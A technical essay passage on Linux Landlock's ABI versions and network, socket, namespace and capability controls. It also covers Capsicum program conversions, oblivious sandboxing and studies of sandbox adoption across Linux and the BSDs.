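A Linux kernel states which Landlock features it supports by a single number, the ABI version. A program reads it by calling `landlock_create_ruleset` with a special flag. Each version includes everything in the earlier ones, and Salaün's October 2026 guide describes twelve:

| ABI version | What it added | First kernel release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, running, creating and removing files | 5.13 |
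| 2 | Moving and linking files between directories | 5.19 |
| 3 | Truncating files | 6.2 |
| 4 | TCP ports | 6.7 |
| 5 | `ioctl` commands on devices | 6.10 |
| 6 | Scoping of signals and abstract Unix sockets | 6.12 |
| 7 | A choice of which refusals to log | 6.15 |
| 8 | Enforcement on all threads at once | 7.0 |
| 9 | Connecting to Unix sockets that have a path | 7.1 |
| 10 | UDP ports; silencing expected refusals in the log | 7.2 |
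| 11 | Setting `no_new_privs` together with enforcement | 7.3 |
| 12 | Linux capabilities and Linux namespaces | **Documented, but not yet in a released kernel** |

Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, listed the changes for Linux 7.3 without mentioning namespaces or Linux capabilities. Version 12 will therefore most likely arrive with Linux 7.4, due around 20 December 2026 according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026). Its details could still change, since in July 2026 Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 12/12] landlock*, numbered the same rules version 11 and used different names for their constants.

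Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, plans to make 7.3 the next long-term release, according to TecAdmin. Servers and appliances often keep such a release for years, so many of them would stay at version 11.

### TCP ports

Network rules work like file rules, with a port number in place of a directory. To let the build tool download packages over HTTPS, Ana's programmer adds:

```c
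struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
    .handled_access_fs  = READ | WRITE,
    .handled_access_net = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_TCP |
                          LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_TCP,
};
/* create the ruleset rs and add the file rules as before */

struct landlock_net_port_attr https = {
    .allowed_access = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_TCP,
    .port = 443,
};
landlock_add_rule(rs, LANDLOCK_RULE_NET_PORT, &https, 0);
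```

The tool can now make TCP connections only to port 443, the standard port for HTTPS, and cannot use `bind` to claim a TCP port of its own. A seccomp filter could not restrict connections by port, because `connect` receives the address and port through a pointer, which the filter cannot follow. Linus Torvalds, in *Commit 136cc1e1*, quotes Salaün as saying that developers reviewed the TCP rules for almost two years before the merge.

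#### What a port rule cannot express

The rule specifies a port but not a host. The March 2025 edition of Salaün's guide presents a rule for port 443 as one for "HTTPS connections", but anyone can run any service on that port. Hijacked code in the build tool could read Ana's SSH key, which the rule on her home directory permits, and send it to an attacker's server on port 443. The rule also allows connections to port 443 on her own computer and on every device in her home network.

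Landlock also does not examine what the process sends, so hijacked code could publish the key on a reputable code-hosting site even if the tool could reach no other site. Landlock alone cannot limit a process to particular hosts, so Sandlock, a launcher for commands run by AI agents, adds host-level rules.

A programmer can restrict a process further by handling both TCP rights and adding no network rules. A helper outside the sandbox then has to make each TCP connection and pass in the socket, as under Capsicum. The sandboxed process can use that socket because Landlock checks `bind` and `connect` but not reads and writes on a connected socket.

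The TCP rules also don't cover Multipath TCP, which spreads a connection over several network paths. They originally blocked it and some other related protocols by mistake, and a later fix confined them to plain TCP sockets to avoid breaking programs that use those protocols. But a Multipath TCP socket can also connect to an ordinary TCP server, so hijacked code may be able to use one to get around the port rules. A seccomp filter can block this, because `socket` receives the protocol as a plain number. Landlock may eventually do so itself, since *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock* mentions separate patches, under review in July 2026, to control socket creation.

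### UDP ports

Before version 10, Landlock could block all of a process's TCP connections but could not stop it from sending UDP packets to any host. UDP, which sends single packets without first setting up a connection, is used for most name lookups and for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, submitted the two rights that control UDP.

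A UDP program can set a destination once with `connect` or give one with each packet, so a single right, `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_SEND_UDP`, covers both. The other right, `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_UDP`, controls the local port. A program that handles both UDP rights and TCP connections needs three rules just to look up host names:

| Right | Port | Why a name lookup needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect or send by UDP | 53 | To send the query |
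| Bind a UDP port | 0 | To receive the reply |
| Connect by TCP | 53 | To repeat the query by TCP when necessary |

The second rule is needed because the kernel automatically gives a socket a temporary local port when the program sends its first packet, and Landlock treats this as binding. Port 0 in a rule stands for any port from the kernel's temporary range. A program doesn't need this rule if it binds its socket before enforcing the ruleset.

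These three rules also let data leak, because they allow UDP packets to port 53 on any host and a DNS lookup can itself carry data. Hijacked code can look up a name that begins with a piece of Ana's key and ends with the attacker's domain, and even an uncompromised name server will forward the query to the attacker.

### Local services and signals

Suppose the programmer removes the rule on Ana's home directory, so the tool can no longer read `~/.ssh`. Ana also runs `ssh-agent`, a background program that holds her keys in memory and signs login requests that other programs send over a Unix domain socket. Hijacked code that can connect to the socket cannot copy her keys, but it can use them to log in to her servers. Her session's `systemd` process is more dangerous still, because it starts programs on request. These programs are not children of the build tool, so they run outside the sandbox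 with all of Ana's authority.

In both cases, the service acts with rights that the caller lacks, which makes it a confused deputy. Landlock's file rules don't help, because the service itself opens the files or starts the program.

#### Scoping

Version 6 adds two scope flags to rulesets, one for abstract Unix sockets and one for signals. With the first, a process can connect to an abstract socket only if it was created in the process's own domain or one nested inside it. So the build tool can start a test server and connect to it, but cannot reach an abstract socket belonging to the rest of Ana's session. The flag matters because Linux applies no file permissions to these sockets.

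The signal flag follows the same rule. Without it, hijacked code could stop Ana's editor or any of her other processes, because Unix lets a process signal others with the same user ID.

Salaün sent corrections to this feature before Linux 6.12 was final (Salaün (2024), *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v6.12-rc7*). Scopes accept no exceptions, so a program that needs one outside service on an abstract socket must either connect before it enforces the ruleset, since existing connections keep working, or leave the abstract socket flag unset.

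#### Sockets with a path

`ssh-agent` and `systemd` normally use sockets with a path in the file system. Scoping doesn't cover these sockets, and neither do the rights to read and write files, because connecting to a socket is a different operation from opening a file. In Landlock's first eight versions, a process could connect to such a socket even in a directory where its rules granted no access, as long as the ordinary Unix permissions allowed it. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, added control over these connections.

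This control, `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_RESOLVE_UNIX`, is a file right, so a program can allow connections to one socket or to all those below a directory. As with scoping, a process can always connect to sockets created within its own domain. Salaün explains in the kernel's design notes that such connections should be harmless. Programmers also don't have to combine two settings for the same sockets, though he leaves open adding a separate scope flag later.

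Some local services, including many databases, listen on TCP ports instead. Only the port rules apply to these services, and they are the same for Ana's own computer as for any other host.

Scoping reduces a process's ambient authority but still differs from capability discipline. The process can connect by name to any socket in its domain without having received a handle, because the kernel bases the decision on domain membership.

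### All threads at once

By default, a ruleset confines only the thread that enforces it, and some programs cannot enforce one before other threads exist. The Go runtime, for example, starts threads before the programmer's code runs.

Before version 8, a program could work around this with a library such as libpsx, which sends signals between threads to make each one issue the same system call. Signal scoping then broke the workaround, because the first thread to enter its new domain could no longer signal the threads still outside. The kernel developers fixed this by always allowing signals between threads of the same process, reasoning that threads are not a security boundary.

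*[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* (Salaün, 2026) replaced the workaround with a flag modelled on one in seccomp. When a program passes `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_TSYNC` to `landlock_restrict_self`, the kernel applies the caller's domain to every thread in a single step. It also turns on `no_new_privs` for the other threads if the caller has it.

The flag overrides any domains that the other threads already had, so a thread with a stricter domain gets the caller's instead. Landlock therefore passes the fourth test, that a process cannot undo its restrictions, more firmly for whole processes than for single threads. This weakens security little, because hijacked code in one thread can already write to the memory of the others.

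### Linux namespaces and Linux capabilities

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system-wide resource, such as the process numbers, the network interfaces or the mounted file systems. These are different from the global namespaces that Capsicum closes. Container software depends on Linux namespaces. Creating most types requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, but creating a user namespace requires no privilege, and the kernel gives the process that creates one every Linux capability inside it.

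These Linux capabilities apply only to resources in the new namespace, so the build tool cannot use them to change the computer's real firewall. But they do let it run kernel code that normally only root can reach. According to *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the attacker in each of its example vulnerabilities creates a user namespace to obtain Linux capabilities and a second namespace in which to use them against faulty code. Hijacked code in the build tool could, for example, create a network namespace and load firewall rules designed to trigger a bug. If the bug gave it control of the kernel, Landlock could no longer restrict it.

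Setting `no_new_privs` does not prevent this, because that attribute only stops a process from gaining rights by running another program. Version 12 adds two controls:

- **Namespace use.** The kernel refuses to let the process create or join any type of Linux namespace that no rule allows. The process keeps the ones it is already in.
- **Capability use.** The kernel refuses every use of a Linux capability that no rule allows, however the process obtained it. The process may still appear to have the capability when it checks, but using it fails with `EPERM`.

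The namespace control also covers calls that only return a descriptor for a new namespace. Otherwise, a process whose rules forbid creating mount namespaces could use such a call to create one, then attach file systems from the new namespace to its current one.

#### Why handle both

The patch description presents either control as sufficient to block the attack, while Salaün's guide warns that using only one leaves a way to reach more kernel code. Both hold. A ruleset that denies everything under one control stops the two-step attack, but a real program may need an exception, and an exception under one control is much broader when the other is missing:

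| Controls in the ruleset | Exceptions allowed | What hijacked code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace use only | User and network namespaces | Create both and use every Linux capability inside them |
| Capability use only | `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Create every type of namespace and use `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in each |
| Both | User namespaces and `CAP_SYS_CHROOT` | Create a user namespace and call `chroot` inside it |

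The last row is the guide's own example. It lets an ordinary program such as Ana's viewer use `chroot`, which normally requires root, without the other privileges that come with a user namespace. To create a network namespace with both controls in place, a process needs one rule for that type of namespace and another for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Requesting the user and network namespaces in a single call does not avoid the capability check.

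Landlock permits any file right that the programmer did not list, including rights added in later kernel versions. But once a ruleset handles Linux capabilities, the kernel denies any capability added later until a rule allows it.

### Running on older kernels

Salaün recommends what he calls a best-effort approach, in which a program drops whatever an older kernel doesn't support and enforces the rest. Suppose the build tool's policy forbids all network use, contact with outside processes and changes outside the project. The table shows what hijacked code could still do on some kernels that people commonly run:

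| Kernel | ABI version | What the policy fails to block |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 10 | None of the operations below |
| 6.12 | 6 | UDP packets; connections to sockets with a path |
| 6.6 | 3 | Also TCP connections, abstract sockets and signals |
| 6.1 | 2 | Also emptying files that the tool may not write to |
| Any, with Landlock disabled | None | Everything |

A kernel can include Landlock but have it disabled, because the system configuration must also list it among the active security modules. The version check fails with `EOPNOTSUPP` if Landlock is disabled, or with `ENOSYS` if the kernel doesn't include it. When the check fails, the guide's example program prints a message and continues without a sandbox.

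Dropping the thread flag, `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_TSYNC`, is especially risky. On Linux 6.12, a program that removes it and continues confines only the thread that made the call. The guide's example code includes a warning about this.

In normal operation, nothing shows whether a ruleset was reduced. `landlock_restrict_self` reports success either way, and the kernel logs only the requests that Landlock refuses, not those it cannot refuse. By default, the kernel also does not log refusals for programs that run inside a domain created by a different program, so a launcher has to request those records with a flag introduced in version 7.

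Best-effort use can occasionally restrict a program more than its author intended. For example, a program that needs to move files between directories may fail on a kernel that supports only the first ABI version.

#### Refusing to run

Salaün argues for best-effort use because people run many different kernels, and a program should protect each user as far as it can. This is convincing for self-confinement. Ana would open her pictures whether or not the viewer had a sandbox, so a partial sandbox leaves her better off than none. If the viewer refused to start, she would only switch to a less careful one.

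Wrapping is different, because the sandbox may be the reason somebody is willing to run the command at all. If Ana uses a launcher to run a script she doesn't trust, and the launcher promises that the script cannot use the network, a kernel without UDP control makes that promise false. The launcher should then check for the version it needs and stop:

```c
int abi = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
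                                  LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION);
if (abi < 10) {
    fprintf(stderr, "This kernel cannot restrict UDP.\n");
    return 1;
}
```

The drawback is that the launcher won't work on Linux 6.12, and an annoyed user may run the script with no sandbox. A launcher can reduce this problem by requiring only the features its guarantees depend on and treating the others as optional. It can also replace some missing features. For instance, a seccomp filter can stop a process from creating UDP sockets, although it cannot allow them for port 53 alone. Sandlock sets a minimum ABI version for its users.

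The ABI version shows which features a kernel has, but not whether bugs in them have been fixed. Landlock lists these fixes separately as errata, and a program can ask the kernel which ones it includes. Salaün advises most programs not to check, since the fixes generally make Landlock more correct or less restrictive, and a program that turned off its sandbox because a fix was missing could leave its user less protected. A launcher that requires a minimum level of protection has more reason to check, because at least one of the bugs, involving directories moved out of a mount, let processes gain access they should not have had.

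## What it takes to convert existing programs

A program that opens everything it needs at the start and then only processes data takes a few lines of code to confine. If a program opens files and connections as it runs, developers have to restructure it or have it rely on a helper outside the sandbox. In the published conversions, the amount of work depends more on the kind of program than on the number of calls a system requires.

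### tcpdump, gzip and Chromium under Capsicum

Watson and colleagues tested their design in 2010 by converting four programs, and they described what went wrong as well as what worked.

#### tcpdump

`tcpdump` prints the traffic on a network. It compiles the user's filter expression, opens a capture device and then loops, turning each captured packet into text. The code that parses packets has a long record of security holes, and anyone who can get a packet onto the network can feed it data. Because `tcpdump` acquires its resources before it parses any packets, converting it to Capsicum took two lines just before the loop, which call `cap_enter` and stop the program with an error message if the call fails.

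The developers then ran `procstat`, a FreeBSD tool they had extended to list the rights on each descriptor a process holds. It showed that the process still had full use of the user's terminal, so hijacked code could have read what the user typed. Six more lines of code limited standard input to status queries and left the two output descriptors writable. The capture device kept all its rights.

When Watson and colleagues converted `tcpdump` to use Capsicum, they found that it could no longer look up host names. The C library waits until a program's first lookup to read `/etc/resolv.conf` and contact a name server, and by then `tcpdump` was in capability mode. They saw this as a general problem, because layered software often delays its setup to start faster, and the delayed steps are scattered through libraries that the programmer did not write. They fixed `tcpdump` by switching to a resolver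 that sends each query to a separate program on the same machine. The delay causes no problem under `pledge`, because the `dns` promise lets the library read its configuration after the process has been restricted.

A similar two-line change to `dhclient` blocked access to the process IDs and system settings that its older sandbox had left exposed. The confined process kept its descriptors for the log and the lease file, and someone would still have to restrict or remove those descriptors.

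#### gzip

The compression program `gzip` runs with the rights of whoever starts it, and its decompression code has had vulnerabilities. It can take a list of files on the command line and needs the user's authority to open each one, so it cannot simply call `cap_enter` at the start. The developers split it into two processes. The main process keeps the user's authority, opens each pair of input and output files, and reads the header. A sandboxed process does the compression.

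The Capsicum version of gzip intercepts calls to the three functions that compress or decompress data. For each call, it sends the sandbox a message containing two descriptors, limited to reading, writing and seeking, and details such as the original file name. The change added 409 lines, about 16% of the program's size, mostly to pack and unpack these messages.

The converted `gzip` at first ran unexpectedly faster than the original because it was using the wrong compression algorithm. The compression level was a global variable, and the conversion had not copied its value into the sandboxed process. The compiler could not catch this because the variable was correctly defined in both processes.

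The sandbox added about 2.4 milliseconds to each run, regardless of how compressible the data was. At a file size of about 512 kilobytes, the run times of the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions came within 5% of each other. The overhead doesn't grow with file size because the main process passes file descriptors to the sandbox, which reads the file directly instead of receiving the data from the main process.

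For this reason they confined `gzip` rather than `libz`, the compression library it uses, whose functions take blocks of memory. Confining a library would protect every program that uses it, without changes to those programs. *Using FreeBSD Capsicum for program and library sandboxing* (Laurie, 2012) describes an attempt to do this with `libtiff`, which decodes TIFF images. Laurie had wrapped enough of the library, invisibly to the calling program, to make "a couple of trivial applications" work.

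#### Chromium

Chromium already ran its page-rendering code in separate processes, and it used a different sandbox on each operating system. Watson and colleagues counted the lines behind each one:

| Platform and mechanism | Lines |
|---|---|
| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 |
| Linux, seccomp | 11,301 |
| Linux, `chroot` with a privileged helper | 605 |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 |
| Linux, SELinux policy | 200 |
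| FreeBSD, Capsicum | about 100 |

Capsicum required one significant change, to the shared memory that the renderers use to deliver finished pages. The FreeBSD version identified this memory by System V numbers, which belong to a global namespace that capability mode blocks access to. The developers switched to code from the Mac version, which uses POSIX shared memory and so works through descriptors. The roughly 100 new lines limit the rights on descriptors for fonts, data files and similar resources, then call `cap_enter`.

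The table makes Capsicum look better than it should. Most of the Windows code forwards system calls to a trusted process that decides whether to carry them out. The seccomp figure is for an early version that permitted little beyond reading, writing and exiting, so Chromium needed a second, trusted thread to make every other call. Filters later removed that need. Capsicum arrived after Chromium's programmers had split the browser into processes, written the messages between them and arranged to pass fonts as open files. The developers concede that 100 lines would not have been enough without that work.

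OpenBSD's conversion uses the same division into processes. According to OpenBSD's 2018 slides, each of the browser's five process types has its own promises. They list `stdio prot_exec recvfd sendfd` for the plugin process and a longer string that includes file access for the utility process.

#### Programs without a convenient division

Notes on the PostgreSQL wiki outline how to convert a large server that wasn't designed for a sandbox. The PostgreSQL database runs a main process that starts many others, and all of them open files by path. The plan begins by opening the data directory at startup and replacing each `open` with an `openat` relative to that directory. More than one step ends with checking what breaks next. The main process must then create its children with `pdfork` and wait for them through process descriptors, because `wait4` fails in capability mode. After that, the C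 library's support for national languages causes further problems.

Even small tools can be awkward to convert. In 2016 a FreeBSD developer converted `praudit`, which prints security audit records, by opening all its input files in advance. cem (2016) reported needing "a number of kludges" to load files early. The C library's file functions also needed rights the program itself never used, such as the right to check how a descriptor had been opened.

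Watson and colleagues called programmability the largest problem for Capsicum and every other form of privilege separation. Splitting a program turns it into a distributed system, so the programmer has to design messages and debug several processes, and cannot easily tell whether the split is in the right place.

### Casper: helpers outside the sandbox

FreeBSD's Casper services spare programmers some of that work. The library `libcasper` runs small helper processes that keep the user's authority and do specific jobs for a confined program. A program such as `tcpdump`, which needs to turn addresses into names, can prepare a helper before it gives up its own authority. Without error checks, the code is:

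```c
const char *types[] = { "ADDR2NAME" };

cap_channel_t *casper = cap_init();
cap_channel_t *dns = cap_service_open(casper, "system.dns");
cap_dns_type_limit(dns, types, 1);
cap_close(casper);
cap_enter();
```

`cap_init` starts the main helper and returns a channel to it. `cap_service_open` uses that channel to open a second one, `dns`, which leads only to the name lookup service. The program then restricts the service to turning addresses into names, closes the first channel so that it cannot request other services, and enters capability mode. From then on it calls `cap_getnameinfo` with the `dns` channel instead of `getnameinfo`. The helper does the lookup and returns the answer.

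Casper fits the capability model well because the program reaches the service through a handle that it can narrow but not widen. However, the helper acts with the user's full authority on requests that may come from hijacked code, which puts it in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Restrictions such as the one on `types` matter as much as the sandbox, because without them hijacked code could ask the helper for anything the service offers.

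Other Casper services look up user accounts, read system settings and make network connections. The `fileargs` service opens only the files that a user named on the command line, which suits tools like `head` and `tail`. These services slow programs down because each runs as a separate process. A recent patch on FreeBSD's code review site avoids starting one by opening the current directory and the root directory in advance and finding the command-line files through them. The patch's author says that this weakens the sandbox slightly. The weakening is more than slight if the program holds both descriptors while it reads untrusted data, because every file lies below the root directory, and only the rights on the descriptor would then limit what hijacked code could open. Another developer asked for a delay because he was building a similar shortcut into `fileargs` that would serve all such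 programs.

### Running unmodified programs under Capsicum

Casper still requires somebody to edit the program. FreeBSD developers have tried for years to confine programs that were not written to use Capsicum, an approach they call oblivious sandboxing. *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum* (Anderson, Godfrey and Watson, 2017) addresses this problem. In *Oblivious sandboxing* (2017), Anderson hoped to confine moderately complex programs such as compilers, but thought the approach might never work for programs as complicated as web browsers.

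The difficulty is that an ordinary program calls `open` with a path, and capability mode refuses every such call. A message on NetBSD's *tech-kern* mailing list in October 2010 had already sketched a way round this, and the library `libpreopen` follows the same idea. Suppose Ana wants to confine her picture viewer without changing it:

1. A launcher opens `/home/ana/Pictures` and gets descriptor 5.
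2. It records that paths below this directory belong to descriptor 5, enters capability mode and starts the viewer.
3. The system loads `libpreopen` into the viewer ahead of the C library, using a setting called `LD_PRELOAD`, so that the library's version of `open` replaces the usual one.
4. When the viewer calls `open("/home/ana/Pictures/cat.png")`, the replacement finds the matching directory and calls `openat(5, "cat.png")`, which the kernel allows.

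The replacement function is only a convenience. If hijacked code bypasses it and asks the kernel for a path directly, the kernel refuses. The kernel also refuses programs that bypass the C library for innocent reasons. kandi's *capsicumizer* page describes a launcher built on `libpreopen` that can run the text editor `gedit`. The page warns that programs built with the official Go compiler cannot open even the files Ana has allowed, because they make system calls themselves.

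The developer who wrote the request for comments on FreeBSD's review site got graphical programs running this way, including their access to the graphics processor. He found the work frustrating because the library must replace each of the many C functions that take a path. An experiment on the blog flak used the same technique with `pledge` on OpenBSD. The test program opened its two permitted files and got an ordinary error for a third. When it tried the third file again through `openat`, which the library had not replaced, the kernel killed it.

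Two later proposals move the translation into the kernel. Stone's *Oblivious Sandboxing with Capsicum and EBPF* proposes small kernel programs that rewrite system calls as they arrive. A proof of concept on FreeBSD's review site lets a process in capability mode use ordinary paths if the process or one of its ancestors has supplied descriptors for the root and current directories. Its author argues that this leaves Capsicum's security model unchanged, since a process still has to provide the descriptors.

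That is true of what the process can reach, but with the patch the program loses the choice of handle that `openat` gives it for each file. The kernel instead applies the same two handles to every path the program names, so a program like Hardy's compiler could no longer keep a user's file names apart from its own. Inside the permitted directories, the patch behaves much like `unveil`.

Progress has been slow. *Oblivious Sandboxing with Capsicum*, the FreeBSD Wiki page for a student project that Anderson supervised, reports that only simple programs could run in an oblivious sandbox. Landlock avoids the problem because programs under it still open files by path.

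### Capsicum on Linux

Google's David Drysdale ported Capsicum to Linux and proposed it to the kernel's developers in 2014, but Linux never adopted it. One obstacle was that the port depended on kernel features that were not part of it. In the comments on LWN's *The inherent fragility of seccomp()* (2017), one reader noted that Linux had still not merged the patch needed for `pdfork`. Another thought that Capsicum would mean rewriting the main C library and most other libraries and applications, adding, "It could be great, but don't claim it's easy." The first reader disagreed about the C library, because programs written for Capsicum would call `openat` anyway.

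Linux has since gained some of Capsicum's features separately. Version 5.2 can return a descriptor for a new process, and version 5.6 added `openat2`, which can refuse any path that leads out of a starting directory. Linux still has no equivalent of descriptor rights and no single switch that closes the global namespaces. The blog post *Writting Secure Programs with Capsicum on FreeBSD* (2023) says that Capsicum will "probably never" come to Linux. That is one programmer's opinion, but Landlock now serves many of the programs that might have created demand for a port.

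### Landlock in scientific programs

A science gateway is a website that lets researchers run a complex scientific program without an account on the computer that hosts it. Such programs are often large, old and written by scientists with little interest in security, and a gateway runs them on files from strangers. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (Brandt, Morris and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the developers of such a program could confine it themselves. With SELinux or AppArmor, the computing centre's security staff would have to write and install a profile for each gateway, and the program could not choose when the profile took effect.

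The timing matters because these programs run on many processors or machines at once and communicate through MPI, a standard message-passing library. MPI has to set up connections when the program starts, but needs no new ones after that. The developers wrote one function that enforces a Landlock ruleset and another that installs a seccomp filter. When they called these before MPI had started, their test programs did not run. When they called them afterwards, but before reading the user's files, the programs mostly worked. The exception was OpenMPI, an MPI library that Landlock stopped from using shared memory on Fedora 40, though it ran on Ubuntu 24.04.

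They converted three astrophysics codes:

- **The Einstein Toolkit**, which simulates objects such as colliding neutron stars, needed one added call for Landlock, placed after its startup routine.
- **Octo-Tiger**, which simulates stars such as white dwarfs, took somewhat more code. Landlock confined only the thread that called it, so the developers had to make every thread in every process do so. The flag that Landlock gained in ABI version 8 would now do this in one step.
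- **FUKA**, which calculates starting data for pairs of neutron stars, got a complete gateway with no user accounts, because the developers relied on the sandbox as the main protection.

The FUKA gateway receives requests in a small front-end process that can read eight system paths, listen on port 80 and connect to one other port. That port belongs to a second process, the worker, which submits jobs through Slurm, the cluster's scheduling program. The developers could not confine the worker in the time they had, because Slurm's commands run as its children, would inherit its restrictions and need a long and varied list of permissions. OpenBSD's default would have helped, since a program started by a pledged process begins without a pledge.

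The Octo-Tiger simulation took about 92 seconds with or without Landlock. This is weak evidence that Landlock adds little overhead in general, because Landlock checks access when a process opens a file or connects to a port, and a simulation spends nearly all its time calculating.

The developers also attacked their own sandbox. They could learn whether a file existed in a forbidden directory by guessing its name, but they could not read it, and a shell started from inside a text editor remained confined. An attempt to restore root's rights to `sudo` with `chmod` failed, which they attribute to Landlock's file rules. Landlock does not control `chmod`, so the refusal more likely came from the ordinary rule that only a file's owner can change its permissions. They also say that Landlock controls Unix domain sockets, but the version in Fedora 40 did not.

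They named UDP as Landlock's main weakness. Hijacked code could have sent data out in name lookups, so they blocked UDP altogether with seccomp. The finding was still correct when they revised the paper in May 2026, but Linux 7.2 has since added rules for UDP ports. A gateway on that kernel can get the same protection from Landlock alone by handling both UDP rights and adding no rules that allow them. Fedora 40 had Landlock ABI version 4, and the UDP rights need version 10, so gateways on systems that old still need the seccomp filter.

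### How many packages use a sandbox

These conversions are the work of specialists. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, measured how common such work is. Between April and August 2023 they downloaded the source code of nearly every package for two Linux distributions, OpenBSD and FreeBSD. They searched the C, C++ and shell files for the calls that start each kind of sandbox, removed calls that appeared only in comments or tests, and checked the remaining packages by hand. They also counted packages that depend on a sandboxed package, and the processes running after a fresh installation:

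| System | Packages | Use a sandbox directly | Depend on one that does | Sandboxed processes after startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%), seccomp | 17% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%), seccomp | 37% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%): 111 `pledge`, 36 `unveil` | 25% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%), Capsicum | 45% | 3 of 47 |

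In the study's text, direct use is below 1% on every system, but its table gives 1.48% for OpenBSD. The dependence figures are a poor measure of protection, because a terminal program counts if some chain of packages leads from it to the OpenSSH client. The direct figures have problems too. Debian builds a separate package for each language of Firefox, and 97 of its 406 sandboxed packages are versions of that browser. A search of C files misses programs written in Go or Rust. FreeBSD's count may also be low because the search terms did not include `caph_enter`, a wrapper that programs can use to enter capability mode.

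No package used Landlock for an actual sandbox; it appeared only in kernel tests and a sample program. Debian 11's standard kernel was older than Landlock, so these results describe 2023 rather than current use.

#### What the converted programs do

Alhindi and Hallett compared packages that use different mechanisms on different systems. On OpenBSD, `arping`, which checks whether a machine on the local network responds, uses two `pledge` promises, one of which alone allows 69 system calls. On Linux, its seccomp filter allows nine and checks the arguments of several. But the seccomp filter in `xwallpaper`, which sets a desktop background, copies the `stdio` promise call for call, so it gains nothing from seccomp's finer control.

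`gmid`, a server for the Gemini protocol (a simpler relative of the web), had to be split in two to use seccomp and Capsicum. Child processes inherit the restrictions of both, and the server runs other people's scripts, which could not have worked under them. `pledge` and `unveil` could confine both halves. Seccomp took 549 lines, `pledge` and `unveil` together took 96, and Capsicum took 28.

#### The reasons they suggest

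The study suggests several reasons for the low figures. A developer has to know every file and system call that a program uses, including those its libraries use. Some programs need restructuring. Mistakes are hard to trace, because `pledge` kills the program and leaves a core file, and seccomp needs an outside tool such as `strace` to show which call failed. The study also cites earlier research in which developers put working features ahead of security.

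These are inferences from code, since Alhindi and Hallett did not ask developers why they had or had not used a sandbox. They found that about four in five packages with seccomp check the arguments of system calls, which usually makes a filter harder to write. This is some evidence against the idea that complexity deters developers, but the data do not include those whom seccomp put off.

### Why OpenBSD's own programs are different

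Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026), in *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils*, conclude that sandboxing is not necessarily as troublesome as the literature often claims. They traced `pledge` and `unveil` through 19 OpenBSD releases. Developers had converted many programs and libraries before the calls appeared in an official release, and adoption then grew roughly linearly. A program's size was a poor predictor of how many calls it contained. Programs mostly asked for the `stdio` promise and for read access to paths, though across the system they used nearly the full range of promises and permissions.

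The two studies are compatible because they counted different software. Ruohonen and colleagues looked at software that OpenBSD's developers maintain themselves, particularly the tools in `/usr/bin` and `/usr/sbin`. Alhindi and Hallett counted add-on packages and left out the base systems of both BSDs, though their check of running processes covers some of that software. On the same release of OpenBSD, 92% of the processes running after startup were sandboxed, compared with fewer than 2% of the packages.

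#### Control of the whole system

That contrast strongly supports the first explanation, that one project controls the whole base system. OpenBSD's developers can add `pledge` to a program without persuading anyone else, and when a conversion shows that a promise is poorly defined, they can change the kernel, the library and the program together. They also supply modules for `pledge` and `unveil` with the system's copy of Perl, and *Tips on using OpenBSD's pledge and unveil in perl scripts* (2024) explains how to use them. An outside author who writes for several systems gets protection on only one of them from the same effort.

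Control over the base system cannot be the whole explanation, because FreeBSD's developers also maintain a complete one, and only three of FreeBSD's 47 processes were sandboxed. The counts are not strictly comparable, because those for Linux and FreeBSD probably include kernel threads, which no sandbox could confine. But the gap is too wide for kernel threads to explain all of it.

#### Ease of the interface

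An easier interface would explain much of the difference between the two BSDs. The survey *source code sandboxing* (2025) compared the length of each system's manual pages with that of a minimal example. Seccomp's documentation was about seven times as long as that of the BSD systems. OpenSSH, which supports most of these sandboxes, also had to change its seccomp code far more often than its code for the others. The essay *why pledge(2)*, by the same author, describes his experience of using seccomp, Capsicum and Apple's sandbox as a "nightmare" of trial, error and copied policies.

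But the same survey found Capsicum's manual and examples as easy to understand as OpenBSD's, and `gmid` needed fewer lines for Capsicum than for `pledge`. Capsicum is difficult because of what must happen before those lines. A programmer can add `pledge("stdio rpath", NULL)` to a program that opens files throughout its life, and tighten it later. The same program would fail at its first `open` after calling `cap_enter`. On OpenBSD, `lowdown`, which converts text documents, is confined in two stages, the first with file access and the second without. Its Capsicum version has only the second stage.

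`pledge` is easier to adopt partly because it requires programs to give up less access. A program that keeps the `rpath` promise counts as converted in both studies, although hijacked code in it can still read any files its user can read, except those hidden by `unveil`. Only 36 of the OpenBSD packages used `unveil`, while 111 used `pledge`.

#### The kind of program

The software also differs. On both BSDs, network programs and small utilities were the two largest groups of sandboxed packages. Many of them work like `tcpdump`, which does a short setup and then runs in a loop. A general collection of packages also includes documentation, fonts, games and libraries. Some of these have nothing to confine, and others, like `libtiff`, run inside other people's programs. Even so, the kind of program cannot explain the gap between OpenBSD and FreeBSD, because their base systems contain many of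 the same tools.

The most likely explanation is therefore that OpenBSD's developers could convert programs because they controlled the base system, and that a small team got through hundreds of them because pledge tolerates half-finished conversions. We can't tell from these figures how much OpenBSD's unusual concern with security also contributed.

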